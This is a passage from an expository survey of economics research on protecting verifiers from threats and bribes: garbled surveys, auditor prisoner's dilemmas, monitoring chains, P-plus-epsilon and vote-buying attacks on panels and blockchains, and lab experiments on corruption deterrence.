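Automatic garbling resembles *randomized response*, an older survey method in which people use something like a coin toss to decide whether to answer truthfully. But a frightened person can ignore the coin and give the safe answer, whereas they can't control what the garbling device records. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predict that randomized response will work no better than asking directly, and their laboratory experiments confirm that automatic garbling works better.

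In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues tried automatic garbling in a survey of workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. When the researchers asked directly, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 percent sexual harassment and 9.9 percent threatening behavior. With garbling, the estimates rose to about 5.9, 6.7 and 14.4 percent.

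These results support the first step of the rule, getting people to complain, but they can't show that managers would behave better if the company investigated the complaints.

### Anonymity, compensation and protection

In the Bangladeshi survey, leaving out details that identified a worker's team did not increase reporting. Without those details, VoxDev notes, the company also no longer learns which manager was responsible. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite similar findings from the United States, where a 2002 law requires public companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. In two studies, stronger promises of anonymity did not make people more willing to report. Anonymity should work better when many people could have made the report, but an owner who can't identify the source may punish everyone. Kenyan communities reportedly kept quiet about corruption in a World Bank project because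 they feared losing future projects.

If the regulator investigates only accused plants, no reward to the verifier can offset the owner's threats in this model, because the owner can always threaten something worse for free. In practice, the harm an owner can do is limited, and a reward that outweighed it would work. With garbling, even a modest reward helps. Raising the verifier's reward from 25 to 50 would let the regulator investigate about 15 percent of unaccused plants instead of 20 percent. But a large reward also tempts verifiers to make false accusations or extort money from clean plants.

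The principal could instead promise to compensate the verifier for any harm. If the verifier trusted that promise, the wage in the first example could fall from 350 back to 200, and the principal would pay compensation only after retaliation. But money can't make up for murder, and the verifier may be unable to prove that a promotion was denied in retaliation.

Protection can reduce the harm or make it more expensive to inflict. Halving the expected harm from 30 to 15 would reduce the necessary wage from 350 to 275, so protection that does this is worth up to 75 a year per verifier. In the garbling example, making retaliation twice as expensive has the same effect as doubling the reward.

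Legal protection doesn't always prevent retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study that found that reports of retaliation against American federal employees rose between 1980 and 1992, even though the law had become stricter. The increase may be partly because employees felt safer reporting retaliation. In a 2013 survey of American workers, 21 percent of whistleblowers still said they had suffered some form of it.

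### What garbling costs

In the example, the regulator has to investigate 20 percent of clean plants to deter dumping. With a verifier whom nobody could threaten, it would not have to investigate any. Without a verifier, it would have to investigate 40 percent of plants at random, so even a verifier who can be threatened halves the number of investigations. The regulator can investigate fewer clean plants when retaliation is more expensive. In an illustration by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the regulator investigates half of the accused and only about 5 percent of the rest.

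Garbling also leaves some violations uninvestigated. If a few owners gain so much from dumping that they do it anyway, a regulator that acts on 40 percent of accusations will ignore 60 percent of the true ones. That policy would be hard to defend after a poisoning. A regulator that wants to investigate every accusation can still deter dumping in the example, but must investigate about 24 percent of the other plants instead of 20 percent.

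Investigations can do more harm if they are costly for clean plants. Suppose each one costs a clean plant 30 in interrupted production. If the regulator investigates 50 percent of accused plants and 30 percent of others, an owner who complies loses 9 on average and one who dumps loses 10. If the regulator raises the rate for plants that aren't accused to 40 percent, complying costs 12 and dumping still costs 10, so the extra investigations lead the owner to start dumping.

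Garbling also protects malicious verifiers, who can blame an investigation on chance. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, a change of policy reduces complaints from 70 percent of cases to 30 percent while corruption rises from zero to 30 percent. The regulator could not reliably infer anything about corruption from the drop in complaints because it had changed the ratio between the investigation rates with and without a complaint.

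Adding verifiers doesn't remove the need for garbling. If the regulator investigates only after a complaint, an owner can threaten all his verifiers at once, and he never has to punish any of them if they all stay silent.

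## Setting verifiers to check one another

Extra verifiers help more against bribery than against threats, because the principal can reward one verifier for exposing another.

### A cheap verifier and an honest one

If the principal can find an auditor who never takes bribes, it can use that auditor sparingly. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) study shareholders who can check on a manager with internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditor and bring in an external one at random.

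In the plant example, suppose the inside verifier has a wage of 50 to lose. An outside audit always finds any dumping, and this time the evidence is still there, so the audit costs the owner 100 and a lying verifier the wage. If the principal audits 27 percent of the plants that the verifier has cleared, an owner who dumps pays a bribe of about 13 and loses about 27 on average to audits. Together these cancel his gain of 40. Without the inside verifier, the principal would have to audit 40 percent of all plants.

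Stopping every bribe takes many more audits than deterring dumping. Once the waste is in the river, the owner can still profit from a bribe unless the principal audits two-thirds of the plants the verifier clears. Doubling the penalty for dumping to 200 raises that share to 80 percent. Kofman and Lawarrée find the same effect in their model, because a harsher punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer. But in the plant example, the harsher penalty also lowers the share of audits needed to deter dumping, from 27 percent to 16 percent.

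### Two verifiers who both take bribes

Some organizations can't use outside verifiers. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, is not allowed to release tax returns outside the Treasury, so outsiders can hardly investigate misconduct there. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) ask what a principal can do if every available verifier is corruptible.

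Suppose the principal sends two verifiers to the plant at the same time. Both find hard evidence of dumping, which they can falsify only with the owner's help. If their reports agree, they get nothing beyond their wages. If the reports differ, the verifier who reports the evidence gets a reward of 60 and the other gets a punishment worth 60. The owner has a stake of 100, so he can offer them 50 each. The table shows what each verifier gains or loses, with the first verifier's result first.

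| | Second verifier reports dumping | Second verifier lies |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier reports dumping | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| First verifier lies | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each verifier does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If the other is honest, telling the truth yields 0 and lying yields −10. If the other lies, telling the truth yields 60 and lying yields 50. But both would do better if both lied than if both told the truth, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

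Splitting the money unevenly doesn't help the owner, because one of the verifiers will get less than 50 and prefer the reward. In general, the reward has to be more than half the stake, and the punishment has to be at least as large as the bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée also cap the reward at the full stake. With a larger reward, the owner and a verifier could arrange for the verifier to expose the dumping and then share the profit.

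The principal never pays the 60, because both verifiers tell the truth and their reports match. A single verifier would need a reward of 100 to turn down every bribe, and would collect it each time there was dumping to report. But with two verifiers, the principal has to pay a second salary.

### Sending the second verifier only sometimes

Kofman and Lawarrée find that the principal can't save on salaries just by sending a second verifier less often and punishing liars more severely.

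Suppose the principal sends a second verifier after half of all clean reports, never tells verifiers whether they are first or second, and offers 90 for exposing a liar. If every verifier expects the others to take bribes, none expects to be exposed, so no punishment, however large, deters them. A verifier who takes a bribe gives up a one-in-three chance of being second and collecting the 90, an expected loss of 30. The owner can afford to pay each verifier about 67, more than enough to cover that loss.

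Always telling verifiers their position doesn't work either. The first will take a small bribe, knowing the owner can also bribe the second. The second wants a bribe of 90, which the owner can still afford.

The solution is to sometimes tell the second verifier that they are second. The principal sends a second verifier only after a clean report, so a verifier who knows they are second also knows that the first lied. That verifier won't accept a bribe below 90, and the owner can't tell which verifiers know they are second.

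Suppose the principal informs half of the second verifiers and the punishment is worth 220. A first verifier who takes a bribe has a one-in-four chance of being exposed by an informed colleague, so an uninformed verifier will accept no less than 62. The owner faces the same risk of exposure and can pay no more than 60, so they cannot agree on a bribe.

A punishment of 220 is far more than a verifier with a wage of 50 can lose in pay. Kofman and Lawarrée have in mind penalties such as disgrace or prison. Such penalties would have to be extreme if second visits were rare. If the principal sent a second verifier one time in ten and informed half of them, the punishment would have to exceed 1,800.

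### Paying someone to break the deal

A principal can also reward a party to the side contract for betraying it. Most of the models so far assume that side contracts are fully enforceable, which rules this out. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) assumes instead that a supervisor can break a deal at some cost. The principal promises to cover that cost if the supervisor reports the deal, and to hand over the profit the agent was trying to protect.

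This works because the agent reveals information by offering a bribe. A contractor who offers an inspector money to say that the ground is hard has more or less admitted that it is easy. An inspector who had only a hunch can now report that to the city. The contractor is therefore better off never making the offer, so the city never has to pay the inspector for reporting it.

The same risk can deter a plant owner. Suppose the verifier's evidence has only a one-in-five chance of leading to the penalty of 100, so the owner expects to lose 20. A bribe of 10 would save him 10 if the verifier kept the bargain. But if the verifier gives the regulator proof of the offer, the penalty becomes certain. The owner should not offer a bribe if he thinks that more than one verifier in nine would turn him in.

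The verifier may report a deal that never happened, or demand money not to. Felli and Hortala-Vallve address this by letting the agent report the threat, with rewards set so that the agent can't use this option to blackmail the verifier. They conclude that the principal can prevent both collusion and blackmail at no cost, whereas Khalil and colleagues found it best to allow some bribery. The difference depends on whether the principal can, in practice, compensate someone for breaking a deal, which may be impossible if the other party is violent.

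False accusations would also undermine the prisoner's dilemma if a verifier could forge evidence alone. At a clean plant, one verifier could report dumping while the other reported none, and the principal wouldn't know which to punish without some way to find out who lied. If it believed the accuser, the liar would earn 60 and the honest colleague would lose 60.

### Two clouds and three contracts

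Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, use an arbitrator to settle such disagreements. The principal, a client that can't check a calculation itself, pays two cloud computing companies to run it and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation, for a fee higher than the cost of hiring both companies.

Each provider would save money by making up an answer, and two providers that agree on the same wrong answer could both go undetected. Hiring more providers would make collusion harder, but Dong and colleagues estimate that moving to the cloud saves companies only 50 to 69 percent of their computing costs. Paying three providers to do the same work would probably use up the saving.

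The proposal uses *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out automatically. In the example below, the client pays each provider 12 for a calculation that costs 10 to run, and the arbitrator charges 30.

In the prisoner's contract, each provider deposits 50 and loses the deposit if the arbitrator finds that the provider cheated. If only one cheated, the other receives what remains of that deposit after the arbitrator's fee. The table shows a provider's profit.

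| Provider's answer | Other provider is correct | Other sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 22 |
| Agreed wrong answer | −50 | 12 |

For the correct answer to always be more profitable, the deposit must be larger than the cost of the calculation plus the arbitrator's fee, which total 40 in the example.

The providers can escape the dilemma with a secret smart contract of their own. One provider, the ringleader, pays the other, the follower, a bribe of 4. Each deposits 70 and forfeits it to the other if it breaks the agreement. If both send the wrong answer, the ringleader makes 8 and the follower makes 16. A follower that sends the correct answer instead makes 22 from the client but loses its deposit of 70.

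The bribe has to be less than the 10 that the ringleader saves by skipping the calculation. If *z* is the profit from being the only honest provider, *d* the deposit with the client and *b* the bribe, the colluders' deposit has to exceed *z* + *d* − *b*. With *z* = 22, *d* = 50 and *b* = 4, it has to exceed 68.

**The traitor's contract.** The client offers this contract to the first provider that reports a deal:

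1. The ringleader signs the colluders' contract and pays its deposit.
2. Before signing, the follower reports the deal to the client and deposits 30 to cover the arbitrator's fee.
3. The follower then signs the colluders' contract and sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps the bribe and gets back its 70. It separately sends the client the correct answer under the traitor's contract.
4. The client calls in the arbitrator, who finds that both providers cheated. Both lose their deposits of 50, but the client returns the follower's 30 and pays it another 82.

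| Outcome | Ringleader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, both answers correct | 2 | 2 |
| Deal, nobody reports it | 8 | 16 |
| Deal, follower reports it | −54 | 26 |

The ringleader can predict the betrayal, so it never proposes a deal. If it did, the client would still pay only 12 for a correct answer, because the two lost deposits would cover the rest of the reward and the arbitrator's fee. A provider that falsely reports a deal when both providers are honest loses its deposit of 30, so it can't profit from the accusation.

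Dong and colleagues argue that the providers can't counter this with another contract, because once the arbitrator is involved, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the colluders' contract could also take the follower's deposit whenever the client disputes two matching answers. A follower who reported the deal would then lose 48, compared with a profit of 16 for keeping quiet.

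Without a betrayal, the client has no reason to dispute matching answers, so a dispute exposes the traitor, much as an investigation exposed the whistleblower in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. The client could hide the betrayal by disputing some matching answers at random, but each unnecessary dispute would cost it 30.

### When two checkers act as one

Each of the two verifiers at the plant makes 50 if they lie together and 60 by exposing the other, so betrayal brings only an extra 10, and only once. If betrayal ends their cooperation for good, a one-in-six chance of another such job after each one is enough to keep them quiet. Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that repetition makes collusion more likely and that the two verifiers must not communicate. They consider this realistic for a government or large company with many verifiers to choose from. Dong and colleagues leave repeated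 dealings to future work.

A side contract that binds both verifiers needs only a small penalty. If each of them lost just over 10 by telling the truth, perhaps because their colleagues would shun them, both would do better to lie.

The dilemma also disappears if both verifiers work for the same firm. The firm makes 100 if both lie, 50 if one exposes the other and nothing if both tell the truth. It will tell both to lie, so hiring two branches of one audit firm gives no more protection than hiring one.

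Verifiers can also agree on a false report by making the same mistake. Suppose each misses contamination at a dirty plant 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 1 percent of the time. If they use the same faulty test kit, both miss it 10 percent of the time, and their reports always match.

If their errors are independent, these two verifiers will disagree in 18 percent of inspections at dirty plants, and the principal will punish one of them for an honest mistake. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this by assuming that verifiers always see the truth. Dong and colleagues require a calculation with a single correct answer, and they treat mistakes as cheating because intent is hard to prove. Pollution readings vary from hour to hour, so they would need a margin for error, and a corrupt verifier could falsify a reading within that margin without being caught.

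### Who checks the last checker?

If a second verifier checks the first, the principal may need a third to check the second. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous one's accusation and can take a bribe to hide what they find.

Suppose the owner will pay up to 100 to avoid a report, so the first verifier needs a reward of 100. That reward also tempts the verifier to accuse owners without looking. If a second verifier exposes 80 percent of false accusations, the penalty for one has to be 125. But a first verifier who is caught will then pay up to 125 to keep the second quiet, so the second needs a reward of 125. By the same reasoning, the third needs about 156, and the tenth about 745.

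Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes fail, no monitor in a chain without collusion will investigate honestly. The result assumes that monitors have no scruples, so he concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. An honest external auditor, like the one in Kofman and Lawarrée's first model, would end the chain.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed arranging monitors in a circle, so that B watches A, C watches B and A watches C. Strulovici objects that this gives monitors indirect control over their own monitors, which makes collusion easier.

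*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor finds. A 2010 draft illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check the till against the night's bills. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he'll report one without looking.

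Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting none on the others. Suppose the effort of counting is as bad for Bob as losing 1 in pay, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She could pay 10 for a correct answer on test nights and about 1.1 on other nights. Bob would then earn an average of 1 a night by always giving the same answer. He would earn 2 by counting, or 1 after subtracting the effort, so slightly higher pay would make counting the better choice.

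Airport security agencies test their staff in a similar way by adding images of bombs to X-ray screens. But the payments have to be larger when the tests are rarer. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay Bob about 100 for catching her.

The contract is designed to stop Bob from being lazy, but it is weaker against collusion. In the draft's main example, the principal secretly tells a worker either to work or to shirk, and pays the monitor for finding out which. The worker could tell the monitor the answer. Rahman acknowledges this, but notes that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium. Strulovici adds that the principal and the worker could collude too. A regulator that tests verifiers with deliberately contaminated samples should therefore avoid telling anyone at the plant.

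## Buying a majority of verifiers

A principal can send several verifiers to the same plant and go by the majority, instead of having them inform on one another. This makes bribery more expensive if the owner pays a fixed sum for each false vote. If each verifier earns 50 and the principal discovers one false report in five, a single verifier costs just over 10 to bribe, while three out of five cost just over 30. But if the owner makes each payment depend on how the others vote, he can sometimes buy the whole panel for less than the price of one verifier.

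### Paying only the losers

A principal who never learns the truth can't punish a false report directly, but can pay each verifier a reward, *P*, for voting with the majority. If everyone expects the others to be honest, the best way to collect *P* is to tell the truth. SchellingCoin, a proposed system for feeding facts about the outside world to blockchain programs, relied on this idea.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits Andrew Miller with a way to break such a system. The briber promises *P* plus a little extra (epsilon) to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority. If the false side wins, the briber pays nothing.

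Suppose a plant dumped its waste, and five verifiers vote on whether it did. Each earns 10 for voting with the majority, and the owner promises 11 to anyone who votes "clean" and ends up in the minority. The table shows what one verifier earns.

| How the other four vote | Votes "dumped" | Votes "clean", no promise | Votes "clean", with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four say "dumped" | 10 | 0 | 11 |
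| Two say each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three or four say "clean" | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the promise, a verifier never does worse by voting "clean" and usually does better. All five therefore vote "clean", so nobody is in the minority, the owner pays nothing, and the principal pays each verifier 10 for a false vote.

Verifiers don't have to believe that the attack will succeed to profit from lying. A verifier who is sure that the others will be honest earns 11 by lying and 10 by telling the truth.

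The verifiers must believe that the owner will pay if he loses, even though he would then have nothing to gain from paying. He could owe 22 to a panel of five, or 550 to a panel of 101, where up to 50 verifiers could vote "clean" and lose. Buterin suggests he could make his promise credible through his reputation, an escrow agent or a smart contract. He can promise far more than the 100 he stands to lose, since he expects to get it all back.

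A strong conscience also makes a verifier harder to bribe. A verifier who would need 15 to make up for lying would tell the truth even if everyone else lied, because joining them earns only 10. To buy that vote, the owner would have to pay verifiers on the winning side too. Buterin assumes that such people don't dominate the panel.

The same attack works in theory against Bitcoin. Its miners, who maintain the record of transactions, earn a reward only if their version of the record wins. That reward was 25 bitcoins in 2015, so an attacker could promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for backing his version if it lost. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that an attacker can't count on winning.

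### Paying for decisive votes

Verifiers who care about the outcome can be just as cheap to buy. Suppose three verifiers live downstream of the plant, and a clean report would cause each of them harm worth 30. If only one of them decided, the owner would have to pay at least 30. With all three voting, he offers each of them 1 for a "clean" vote, plus another 30 if that vote is decisive.

If the other two verifiers agree, the third's vote changes nothing, so he or she might as well vote "clean" and take the 1. If the other two disagree, a verifier who votes "clean" loses 30 but earns 31. All three therefore vote "clean". Since no single vote was decisive, the owner pays only 3 in total for a report that does 90 worth of harm.

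Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, finds that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from others. Dal Bó (2004), a draft of the article, shows that this works on committees of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity. Discussing the offer beforehand doesn't help the members unless they can make binding agreements.

Dal Bó suggests this may help explain why some groups in the United States receive political benefits worth thousands of times what they spend on influence. The result assumes a single briber, though, and the votes would no longer be free if a rival were already bidding for them.

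A briber may get a similar discount by persuading people that their votes don't matter. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony that Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believed him would expect their vote to have little effect on the verdict, and might sell it cheaply.

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman) applies this reasoning to blockchains. Suppose a successful attack would cost each of 100 miners 10, and one miner's decision to join raises the attack's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Joining then costs that miner 0.5 on average, so the attacker could buy 51 miners for about 26, even though the attack would destroy 1,000. A single owner of all the mining power would want 1,000.

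### How large the principal's budget must be

A principal who eventually learns the truth can pay verifiers for accuracy instead of agreement. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies how much the principal must pay when the verifiers are experts estimating a probability.

In their example, a city asks experts how likely a severe flood is in the next five years. It then spends $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in the experts' average estimate. After five years, it pays each expert according to how accurate their own estimate was. An expert with no other interest in the decision does best by being honest.

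But a small exaggeration costs an expert little. Under a standard payment rule, halving an exaggeration halves its effect on the city's spending but cuts the expert's expected loss to a quarter, so an expert who gains from higher spending can always profit from exaggerating a little. Suppose 20 experts share a budget of $5 million, and one of them secretly receives 0.1 percent of whatever the city spends. That expert profits most by adding 6 percentage points to the estimate, which raises spending by $300,000. The expert gains $300 from the increase and loses $150 in expected pay.

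Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a limited budget can rule out this kind of distortion, unless the city ignores the experts. When the experts' outside interests are small, the distortion in the worst case is at least about

(1/16) × (γ/β) × Δ,

where γ is the combined strength of those interests, β is the budget, and Δ is the *sensitivity* of the decision, a measure of how much it changes as the experts change their reports. If the decision depends on the experts' average, sensitivity rises with the square of how steeply spending responds to that average, and falls roughly in proportion to the number of experts.

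Decision rules with a sharp threshold are the hardest to protect. If a city builds a bridge only when the estimate reaches 80 percent, a tiny exaggeration can change the decision, and no budget rules that out. A majority vote has the same weakness. The principal can reduce this weakness by making the probability of acting rise gradually with the reports.

If the outside interest is a bribe, a large enough budget can prevent it, because the briber has to pay for every distortion. Suppose a construction company earns a profit of 5 percent on the barriers and offers one of the 20 experts 0.1 percent of the city's spending. The exaggeration is worth $15,000 to the company, but the bribe costs at least $30,000, because the city spends at least $30 million. The company therefore doesn't offer it. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate budgets that are enough to keep every expert honest:

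| Number of experts | Sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million |
| 20 | $5 million |
| 100 | $1 million |

These budgets are for the *adaptive-payment mechanism*, which penalizes errors most heavily where they would change the decision most. For example, suppose a city relies on one expert, and its spending rises steadily as the expert's estimate goes from 40 to 60 percent but is constant outside that range. A small exaggeration within the range costs the expert six times as much as the same exaggeration outside it. In the flood example, spending rises at the same rate throughout, so the mechanism is the same as the standard rule.

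If *v* is the briber's gain per dollar of spending, the mechanism keeps everyone honest when β/*v* is at least six times the sensitivity divided by the lowest amount the city might spend. No mechanism can guarantee honesty if β/*v* is below the sensitivity divided by 16 times the highest amount. The two results use slightly different measures of sensitivity, but for decisions like the city's they grow at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The budget the mechanism needs therefore grows with the briber's gain at close to the lowest possible rate. With 20 experts, however, the impossibility result rules out only budgets below about $3,000, while the guarantee starts at $5 million.

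The guarantee also assumes that the company pays experts a share of *all* the city's spending. If it paid only on spending above the guaranteed $30 million, and the experts put the flood risk at 10 percent, the same bribe would cost about $10,300 and be worth offering. The model leaves out bribes that depend on other people's reports, like those in the P plus epsilon attack. Although the same budget achieves more with more experts, each one earns less, which may reduce the effort they put into their estimates.

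### Contracts that enforce the bribe

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) shows how smart contracts can enforce a bribe that no court would. The paper introduces three contracts for bribing validators on Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators each deposit 32 ether and vote on which record of recent transactions is correct.

| What the contract buys | Estimated cost |
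|---|---|
| Votes to replace a recent block of transactions | Less than 0.09 ether in total, about $334 |
| A validator's departure from the network | 9.23 ether each, about $41,000 |
| Influence over the random draw that selects future block proposers | Set by auction |

Votes are cheap to buy because a bribe only has to exceed the small reward for voting honestly. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues argue that validators' deposits, about $115 billion in total, protect the network from such attacks far less than many people assume, because none of the three bribes requires validators to do anything that would forfeit their deposits.

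A low price doesn't guarantee that a bribe will succeed. By their formula, a briber who controls 20 percent of the deposits needs about 42 percent of the rest to belong to validators who will take bribes. Paying validators to leave is also expensive on a large scale. Raising the biggest group's share of the network from 23.9 percent to 33 percent would require about 318,000 other validators to leave, which would cost about $13 billion. The briber would lose money unless they had an outside source of profit.

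The briber deposits the money in the contract, which pays any validator who proves that they did what the briber asked. The two sides never have to meet or trust each other. Each contract costs less than $8 to set up, and claiming a bribe costs less than $2. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect that validators could eventually use software to accept profitable bribes automatically. They think the public record of payments may deter some validators, but that cryptography could hide the details.

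In this demonstration, Soóki-Tóth and colleagues measured the cost of running the contracts and modeled how validators would respond, but they didn't bribe anyone.

### Bribes offered to real jurors

Jurors on Kleros, an online court that runs on Ethereum, did receive such offers. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* (2022) explains that the court draws jurors at random from a panel with relevant expertise, and the majority decides the case. A blockchain can make a briber's promises reliable, although the post says that running on one makes the court's process very hard to manipulate.

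Kleros' *Cryptoeconomic Deep Dive Doges on Trial* describes smart contracts that offered P plus epsilon bribes in seven disputes. In six of them, the contracts made offers to jurors in the first two rounds, with different amounts for epsilon. In the seventh, the offer was for the last round, after which nobody could appeal.

These offers show that someone can carry out the attack in a working court, but they are weaker evidence of whether jurors will accept them. In the second round of the first six disputes, many jurors didn't vote, apparently because network fees were unusually high. The case also can't show how common such bribes are.

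### Making a panel harder to buy

If ballots are secret, the owner can't see individual votes and can pay only for the result. The P plus epsilon promise then fails, because he would have to pay honest and dishonest verifiers alike if he lost. The three downstream verifiers would also cost more to bribe, since he would have to promise two of them just over 30 each for a clean report, or about 60 in total.

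The votes must stay secret permanently, because the owner can wait to pay the bribes until the votes are revealed. If the principal publicly rewards everyone in the majority, those payments reveal the votes. A verifier can also give up secrecy voluntarily. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* describes how jurors could write a smart contract that destroys their own deposit unless they vote a certain way.

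Secrecy also protects corrupt verifiers from blame. Suppose the downstream verifiers could lose their positions over a false report. If votes are public, only those who voted "clean" are replaced. If votes are secret, the public can't tell who lied, so it replaces all three. In Dal Bó's model, the cost of buying the panel depends on how much a verifier values the position:

| Value of the position | Cost with public votes | Cost with secret votes |
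|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 80 | 220 | 220 |

When a verifier's position is valuable enough, secret voting no longer makes bribery more expensive, and public votes let the principal keep the honest verifiers. Dal Bó therefore favors secret ballots in general elections and public votes in legislatures, if voters are well informed about what their representatives are deciding.

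If all three verifiers have to agree before the plant gets a clean report, every "clean" vote is decisive and the owner has to pay 90. But one verifier who is mistaken or extorting the owner could block a clean report for an innocent plant. Dal Bó also considers letting the panel hear the owner's offers and then vote secretly on whether to switch to unanimity. If any one member can force the switch, the price is again 90. It falls to 60 if two members have to support the switch, and to 30 if all three do.

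**Deposits.** Buterin describes a proposal by Paul Sztorc in which verifiers put down deposits and those in the minority lose more the closer the vote is. With a deposit of 200, the owner would have to promise 211 to anyone who loses a close vote. On a panel of 101, he would need up to 10,550 to back his promise, instead of the 550 he would need without deposits. The attack would still cost him nothing if it worked, so deposits only keep out bribers who can't raise the money. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) sees this as a general problem with such systems, which withstand attackers only up to a certain size. Large deposits also punish verifiers who make an honest mistake in a close case.

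The five verifiers could agree that three will vote "dumped" and two will vote "clean". The report would be true, and together they would earn 52 instead of 50, of which the owner would pay 22. But each of the three voting "dumped" would earn at least as much by switching to "clean", and more if anyone else broke the agreement. Buterin doubts that the verifiers could keep to such an agreement.

With appeals, a second panel could decide which members of the first deserve their rewards, a third could judge the second, and so on. The owner would then have to corrupt the later panels too. But Buterin points out that if verifiers expect the owner to buy a later round outright, those in earlier rounds have a reason to go along. The offer in the last round of the Kleros dispute targeted this weakness.

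An appeal to an honest outside court works better. If the court overturns the clean report, all five verifiers count as losers, so the owner owes them 55 on top of the penalty of 100. The court would have to review about 26 percent of clean reports to make dumping unprofitable. The earlier case with a single corruptible verifier required 27 percent, so in this example the other four verifiers add almost nothing.

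Choosing verifiers randomly at the last minute makes it harder for the owner to negotiate with or threaten them. It does little against a smart contract that offers the same bribe to whoever is chosen. Ethereum also announces validators' duties at least 6.4 minutes in advance, which is plenty of time for software to find and accept an offer.

A bribe is worth less to a verifier who doubts that the owner will pay. Suppose a verifier expects the others to be honest, so that a truthful vote earns 10. If he sees a 90 percent chance that the owner will keep his word, a promise of 11 is worth only 9.9 to him, and he will vote truthfully. If the owner promises 20 instead, he only has to persuade verifiers that he is more likely than not to pay. A smart contract removes most of the doubt, because verifiers can check that the money is there and see the conditions for releasing it.

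## Laboratory experiments with human verifiers

Ortner and Chassang's wage lottery works only if a plant owner realizes that small bribes will often fail and large ones will cost too much. Jing and Riyanto (2022) tested this in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence* with 198 students in Singapore, who earned an average of S$14 for about an hour.

### Random wages with real money

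The students played in pairs for 24 rounds, then swapped roles and played 24 more. The instructions never mentioned crime or bribery.

1. A computer draws the monitor's wage at random. The monitor sees it, but the employee knows only the odds.
2. The employee chooses a production method. Method B earns 20 units more than method A, but brings a fine of 40 if the monitor reports it.
3. The employee can offer the monitor money to report method A. A monitor who accepts has to keep the deal.
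4. If the report is false, the computer discovers it with a known probability and cancels the monitor's wage.

The game had six versions, each played by different students. In two of them, the theory predicts that every employee will choose method B and pay a successful bribe of 15. The other four raised either the detection probability or the wages by half, which should have stopped all violations.

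| Chance of discovering a false report | Average wage | Violations predicted | Actual violations | Rounds with an accepted bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 100% | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 11.5 | 0% | 48.2% | 23.1% |
| 50% | 17.25 | 0% | 54.5% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 23 | 100% | 53.4% | 31.6% |
| 37.5% | 23 | 0% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| 25% | 34.5 | 0% | 58.5% | 36.5% |

The random wages did not have the effect the theory predicts. When detection started at 50 percent, better detection and higher wages both reduced bribery. Violations fell less, and only the drop in violations after better detection was close to statistically significant. When detection started at 25 percent, neither change made a clear difference.

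This is a harsh test because the students had very little reason to obey. In every version, half the wages were zero, and a monitor with no wage has nothing to lose by lying. An employee who chose method B and offered 1 unit could expect to succeed half the time and lose only half a unit on average, or about 2.5 Singapore cents. Raising the other wages doesn't change that. If only four monitors in ten had gone unpaid, the same gamble would have cost more than 4 units. A principal who uses a lottery should probably pay more than the theoretical minimum, since people won't reliably obey a rule to save a few cents.

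The experiment also can't show whether random wages are better than a fixed wage, because all six versions used random wages. About a third to a half of violations ended without an accepted bribe, and the theory relies on bribery failing in this way. But some monitors may have refused out of honesty, and we can't tell how many without a version in which employees knew the wage.

Employees seem to have learned the odds by experience instead of calculating them. In the versions that started at 50 percent, those who faced better detection committed fewer violations from the start. Those who faced better-paid monitors at first broke the rule as often as the comparison group and cut back only gradually. Employees were also more likely to choose method B if their last bribe had succeeded. A plant with three audits a year, like those in Gujarat, would need eight years to get as much practice as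 these students got in 24 rounds.

When the chance of detection was 25 percent, better-paid monitors took bribes slightly more often. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that higher pay can backfire. Jing and Riyanto call it a potential "Cobra effect", after a story about an Indian bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. Employees who expected to face better-paid monitors offered larger bribes, averaging 5.63 instead of 4.65.

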